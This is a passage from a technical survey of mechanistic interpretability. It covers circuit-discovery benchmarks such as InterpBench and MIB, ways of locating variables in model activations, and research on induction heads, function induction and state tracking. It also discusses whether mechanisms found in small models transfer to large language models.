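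Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models, patching in activations from other inputs. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing over connections was a close third, followed by probing over whole components and then plain attribution patching. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score for plain attribution patching about 91 percent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

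The training method may partly explain this result. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every patching test. Small gradients would hurt plain attribution patching for the same reason as in the example above. ACDC may also have had an advantage because it searches with the same kind of patching used to train the models.

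### The same methods on language models

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, compares methods on four tasks, some well studied and others new: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and a small transformer trained, like those in InterpBench, to identify indirect objects using a known circuit.

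Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from another prompt:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of full model − score with everything replaced)

If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced, and 2 for the circuit, then faithfulness is 3/4. The benchmark calculates faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections upwards, and averages its distance from 1, so a lower score is better. For the model with a known circuit, it reports AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it.

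The table shows results for indirect object identification.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5-0.5B (lower is better) | Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
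| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average across the language models and tasks. On the known circuit, however, five other methods beat it, and it tied with information flow routes, a method that does no patching and keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input. On Llama, information flow routes did worse than choosing connections at random.

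In *MIB*, the methods ranked differently on the known circuit than on the language models. Patching each connection separately changed rank the most. It was the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. This comparison is weak, though, because the method was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. For the other nine methods, the rank correlation between GPT-2 Small and Qwen is about 0.9, but the known circuit's rank correlation is only about 0.35 with GPT-2 Small and 0.6 with Qwen.

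Some of the disagreement must come from the scoring. A method can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour without finding the right connections, or find most of the right connections but miss an important one. The faithfulness test also patches in activations from other prompts, which favours methods that search the same way. This may be why using average activations scores well on the known circuit and poorly on GPT-2 Small. Scoring the known-circuit model both ways would help separate these explanations.

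Plain attribution patching came last on InterpBench, but on Llama it did as well as integrated gradients at indirect object identification and slightly better on the harder science questions. ACDC, one of the two best methods on InterpBench, isn't in the main *MIB* comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have kept its lead. Integrated gradients did well on both benchmarks. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which also used MIB, the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

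### Locating a variable

The second track of *MIB* is about finding where a model represents a variable. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is first in one question and third in another, and the two questions use different letters for their choices. Patching only the position from the second question into the first should make the model output the letter of the first question's third choice.

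DAS uses labelled examples to learn which directions to patch. The other methods use labels only to select from a fixed set of candidates, such as the individual entries of the activation vector ("neurons" in the benchmark) or the latents of a published SAE. The table gives the percentage of patches that had the predicted effect in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
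|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Letter of the right answer, same questions | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Whether to carry the one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS was expected to win because it gets the most supervision from the labels. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is more informative because both get the same supervision, and the SAE latents did no better than neurons on any of these variables. People had chosen the variables in advance, as with the squares of a board game, so an SAE that divided them up differently would score lower. Still, these results give little reason to use an SAE to control a variable that one can already name.

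Without a known mechanism, it is hard to tell why a method failed, as the results for carrying show. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying the one, patching in "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. No method did this reliably in Llama, and all of them performed at about chance in Gemma-2-2B. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may not use one. The second explanation fits the evidence that Llama adds by combining remainders for several periods, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

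*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that entries using nonlinear maps improved substantially on earlier results in this track. Such maps may find variables that linear methods miss, but they are also flexible enough that some of the gain could come from fitting a variable to activations that the model uses for something else.

### Is a known circuit a fair test?

Critics can object that researchers know these circuits only because they altered the training to produce them. The differences from ordinary models are large. In the InterpBench model for indirect object identification, patching the median component of the circuit changed the answer 99 percent of the time, and patching components outside it had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 Small with the circuit people had found by hand. Patching a component in the circuit changed the answer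 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for components outside it. (They left out the first MLP, which nearly always changed the answer but which the original researchers had not classified.)

GPT-2 Small probably spreads a task over components that can replace one another, and strict training removes this redundancy. A method could therefore do very well on InterpBench and still fail on a model where no single component matters much. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so a method never has to separate the circuit from everything else a language model does.

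The argument for testing on models with known circuits is that natural models don't have a reliably known circuit to check against. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits they used as ground truth probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. A method that corrected those mistakes would score lower. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in their small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models either. Lindner and colleagues similarly call tests on compiled models a minimum bar.

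Testing a method on known circuits first is a sensible default, but a method that fails there may still work on language models. ACDC with corrupted inputs did poorly on compiled models and well on GPT-2 Small. Lindner and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. Known circuits seem most useful for finding out why a method fails. For example, a researcher can then check whether the problem with small gradients also occurs in a language model.

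### When several circuits are right

Scoring a method against a known circuit also assumes there is one right answer. But Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits and several algorithms can fit the same small Boolean network equally well.

A small invented network shows how this can happen. It should output 1 if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four components:

- P is 1 if at least one input is 1.
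- Q is 1 if both are.
- R is 1 if only a is.
- S is 1 if only b is.

The network calculates (P − Q) + (R + S) and answers 1 if the total is above one half. If an analyst sets R and S to zero, P and Q still give the right answer for every input. R and S also give the right answer for every input if the analyst sets P and Q to zero instead. Each pair is therefore a sufficient circuit and neither is necessary, but they suggest different algorithms. P and Q check for "at least one but not both", while R and S check the two possible cases separately.

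Strict training avoids much of this ambiguity by penalising a network whenever a component outside the chosen circuit affects its answer. GPT-2 Small had no such training, so two methods could return different circuits that are equally faithful. No score based on behaviour alone would show which was better, and an analyst might have to report both. This problem is specific to circuits, since a prediction about the effect of a single patch can still be tested.

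### Variables that the output doesn't use

Researchers can also know a formula for the task, find every quantity in it inside the model, and still be wrong about how the model gets its answer. In May 2026, Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right. The formula is:

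answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For example, 100 in base 7 is 202. For D = 2, the formula gives ⌊100/49⌋ mod 7 = 2 mod 7 = 2. The models were right on 99.8 percent of new combinations of number and base.

The formula suggests that a model first calculates Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, then the remainder. Linear probes seemed to support this. At the position of the token for D, a probe predicted Bᴰ almost perfectly (R² = 1.00) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96). A linear model given only N, B and D reached R² values of 0.25 and 0.50 for the same two quantities.

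Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions receive from the D token. They ran the model on a second prompt and patched only what attention carries from that token to those positions.

| What differed in the second prompt | Original answer kept | Answer changed to the second prompt's |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.8% |

This route carried only D. If it had carried the quotient, changing N or B should also have changed the answer. A search similar to ACDC found that N, B and D reach the output mostly along separate routes. The models still got 93 percent of answers right with only about a fifth of the candidate connections.

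The quotient may be readable at the D token for reasons that have little to do with how the model uses that token. Probes could predict the intermediate quantities fairly well even in networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output may be partly detectable at other positions. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the model may well calculate the quotient there.

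## Which other mechanisms found in small models also appear in language models?

Outside arithmetic, the induction head is the best-known mechanism that researchers found in small models and later in large ones. It is the second of the two heads in the circuit that continues repeated text.

### How an induction head works

In a string that contains A B and then A again, a previous-token head marks B's position as "preceded by A". At the second A, an induction head in a later layer uses that mark to attend to B and raises B's logit.

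Induction heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. This rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, show the effect on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once a model forms these heads, it gets much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which spans several tokens and appears repeatedly. It also gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has always come before "Dursley" until then.

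Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in two-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs, where they could read the mechanism from the weights. One-layer models had none. To test whether the missing first step was the reason, Olsson and colleagues changed how each head computes its keys:

new key at position j = s × (key at position j) + (1 − s) × (key at position j − 1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. This change lets a head search for the token before a position without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner in training.

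### Toy language models

The two-layer models in which researchers found induction heads were toy language models, which are trained on ordinary text like large models but have only a few layers. They fall between models trained on algorithmic toy tasks and full language models. An analyst can still read many of their weights, but no exact rule defines the correct output, nobody can list the variables, and the model has to do many things at once.

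The main advantage of small language models is that they learn from the same kind of data as large ones, so a mechanism that helps one predict text should usually help the other. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that copying could help predict 31.7 percent of tokens in a standard collection of training text, because those tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. Copying is therefore very useful to a model of any size, while addition mod 113 would help it predict almost nothing.

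Toy language models may still be misleading about how important a mechanism is. They have too few layers to learn mechanisms that need more depth, so they may use a simple mechanism for a task that a larger model performs in another way.

### Finding induction heads in large models

Reading induction heads from the weights becomes much harder once a model has many layers and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined them by a behavioural test. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Ordinary knowledge of language is no help here, so the model can predict the second half only by copying the first. A head passes if it does two things:

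- At each repeated token, it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence.
- It raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This test is a small algorithmic task that researchers can run on any language model without retraining it. They know the right answer for every input, which isn't true for most of what the model does.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. The heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models got better at in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss, and then stayed roughly constant.

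In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this in-context learning. The largest models were not tested this way, so the evidence for them was only the coincidence in timing and some examples of what individual heads did. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also helped to translate. Given an English sentence followed by its French version, it attended to the English word whose translation came next. Another head, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines in the right category.

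From this evidence, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They called the evidence for large models correlational and warned against extrapolating too confidently from small models.

### How much in-context learning do they explain?

The warning was justified. People also use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt.

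In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

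Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct but easy to confuse. In seven of the 12 models studied, no head was in the top 2 percent for both. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, so ablating many induction heads tends to remove some function-vector heads too.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while protecting the top 2 percent of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two removals had similar effects.

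The results were different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though less so as models grew. Induction heads clearly exist in large models and help with repeated text, but they don't explain most few-shot learning there.

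Induction heads might still be necessary during training. Many function-vector heads scored highly as induction heads at first, then lost that behaviour as they became function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded every token that completed a repeated pair, so training did not directly reward copying. The model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 percent on the attention part of the test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. In a control run that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens, copying developed normally.

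The model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean it was better at working out tasks, since the ordinary model may have lost points by copying wrong answers from the examples.

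This is good evidence that models can learn from examples without the usual abrupt formation of strong induction heads. Weak induction heads may still play a role, because the training reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, averaging only 4 to 6 percent on translation.

### From copying tokens to copying functions

In some language models, a circuit like the one for copying seems to apply a function inferred from the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models false sums such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5", then asked for 3 + 3, which should be 7 under the same pattern. All six models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, could follow the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples. The expected answer never appeared among the examples in this test, so the models couldn't copy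 it.

To find the mechanism, they patched activations from ordinary sums into Gemma-2 9B while it worked on the false ones, and looked for heads that changed its answer from 7 back to 6. They found three groups:

1. Previous-token heads work at the answers in the examples. At the 3 in "1 + 1 = 3", they attend to the equals sign, where the model had presumably expected a 2. Ye and colleagues think these heads register the discrepancy.
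2. Function induction heads work at the last equals sign. They attend to the earlier answers and write "add one" into the residual stream.
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with other information to produce the answer.

The first two groups are arranged like an induction circuit. One head stores something about the previous position, and a later head retrieves it when a similar position comes up. In these groups, though, the later head retrieves a change to make instead of a token to repeat.

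Changing the outputs of six function induction heads was enough to control whether the model followed the false pattern. With 16 examples, the model followed it 86 percent of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with the ones the same heads produced on ordinary sums, the model stopped following the pattern entirely and got every ordinary sum right. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

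They also added the heads' outputs to a prompt that contained no addition, such as "2 = 2, 3 =". One head raised the logit of the next number, another raised those of all larger digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it. Nine heads together implemented "add one", but none did so completely on its own.

Replacing the outputs of the same six heads substantially reduced the model's accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to every sum, moving each multiple-choice answer along by one letter, shifting letters in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. The model retained some ability on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other components must help with those tasks.

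The base-8 results also show a limit. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic and 43 in base 8, so the model can sometimes get the right answer by adding 2 to the ordinary sum. But it has to distinguish the sums that need this correction from those that don't. In sums like this one, which need it, the model left the ordinary answer unchanged 83 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues also found all three groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although the consolidation heads were less clear in Mistral. This makes it unlikely that the circuit is specific to Gemma. However, every function they tested was some kind of shift, and they haven't shown that these heads matter in naturally occurring text. They also acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

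### Tracking a state through many changes

Evidence for transfer is much weaker for state tracking. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on text and some randomly initialized, to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. A transformer that updated the order after every rearrangement, as a person probably would, would need about one layer per rearrangement, and these models have far fewer layers than that.

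Instead, some models seem to use an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements in a tree. For eight rearrangements, it works as follows:

| Layer | What the last position contains |
|---|---|
| Before the first | The eighth rearrangement |
| 1 | The combined effect of the last two |
| 2 | The combined effect of the last four |
| 3 | The combined effect of all eight |

Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* had used a similar construction to prove that transformers can simulate automata with few layers.

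Other models first compute whether the rearrangements amount to an even or odd number of swaps. With five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. They then use what looks like the same tree to find the right order among the remaining 60.

Li and colleagues distinguished these algorithms by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restoring the original activations at the first few positions, one layer at a time. If the model combines rearrangements in a tree, information about the first one moves to exponentially later positions in deeper layers, so restoring only the early positions there no longer recovers the original output. The results of this test and of linear probes for the order of the objects matched this prediction. The researchers acknowledge that a more complicated mechanism could also explain both results.

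Two models could learn different algorithms even when they differed only in the order of their training examples. Models that used the tree alone generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues leave open how a language model tracks changing facts in a story. They point out that fine-tuned models sometimes reuse circuits from pretraining, so the tree might already exist in language models. Pretrained Pythia models did tend to learn the tree alone, while those that started from random weights tended to compute even or odd first. But pretraining can influence the choice of algorithm without teaching the algorithm itself, which could explain this result. Models also always learned the tree alone after training on artificial documents that mixed a few topics, each with its own preferred symbols, and such documents give a model little reason to track a state.

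*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a different mechanism for stories. Suppose Ann fills a cup with tea, Ben fills a jar with milk, and neither sees what the other does. In the proposed mechanism, the model numbers the characters, objects and contents in order of appearance. Ann is character 1, the cup is object 1 and tea is content 1. When someone asks what Ann thinks is in the cup, the model makes two lookups:

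1. It uses "character 1, object 1" to find "content 1".
2. It uses "content 1" to find the word "tea".

This resembles an induction head more than a tree of rearrangements, because the model attaches a label to an earlier position and later searches for it, as an induction head does. But it doesn't count against the tree, because the tasks are too different. The story about Ann only requires the model to retrieve a fact, whereas the order of several objects depends on every swap. A language model could also track facts with many narrow rules, as Othello-GPT seems to track its board. A fairer test would describe a series of swaps in ordinary sentences and apply Li and colleagues' patching test to a language model that had not been fine-tuned for the task.

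### What makes two mechanisms the same?

Attention heads have no fixed order within a layer, so even if two models both use the third head of layer 5 for the same job, the matching position isn't meaningful. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five ways in which mechanisms in different models could correspond. The table applies them to induction heads and to a case where a mechanism fails to transfer. Small networks use a clock-like algorithm for modular addition, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use it for arithmetic with months.

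| Criterion | Induction heads in small and large models | Small modular-addition networks and months in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function: doing the same job | Yes, both copy repeated random tokens | Partly, since Llama often fails when the sum passes the end of the year |
| Position: being at a similar depth | Roughly | Hard to compare, because the small networks have one layer |
| Development: forming at a similar point in training | Yes, in the same early period | Unknown |
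| Relations: working with other parts in the same way | Usually, with a previous-token head | No, Llama adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month |
| Configuration: having similar weights or geometry | Mostly tested in small models | Both have circles, but Llama doesn't add with its circle of months |

Function alone is too weak to show that a mechanism transfers, though Trott considers it the minimum requirement and treats the other criteria as additional evidence. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second type of induction head. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This type would pass the random-token test even though it works differently from the first, so anyone claiming to have found the same mechanism should also check which heads work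 together. Similar geometry is also weak evidence, as the circle of months shows.

Trott tested two of the criteria on previous-token heads, which supply the first step of an induction circuit. The study covers four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. The layer where it appeared varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, it tended to be layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. An analyst who checked only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model didn't have these heads.

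However, Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the model's predictions. All the models also had the same design and training data, which makes similar timing more likely.

### How often do mechanisms transfer?

Nobody seems to know what share of the mechanisms found in small models also exist in large ones. Published successes probably overstate the share, because failed searches are less likely to be published. Proving that a mechanism is missing is also hard, since researchers may have searched in the wrong place.

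Induction heads are also an unusually favourable case. Trott notes that their function is closely tied to predicting the next token and involves the tokens themselves rather than abstract concepts that people chose in advance. Function induction isn't a separate example of a mechanism carrying over from small models, because researchers found it in large models and recognised it by its similarity to induction heads.

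Many of the positive results come from the same few families of models. Seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied were Pythia models, and four were versions of GPT-2. Trott points out that the models available for research aren't a representative sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

Researchers could estimate the rate properly by listing mechanisms from small models in advance, searching for each one in the same varied set of language models, and publishing every result. They would also have to decide beforehand which of Trott's criteria a match must meet.
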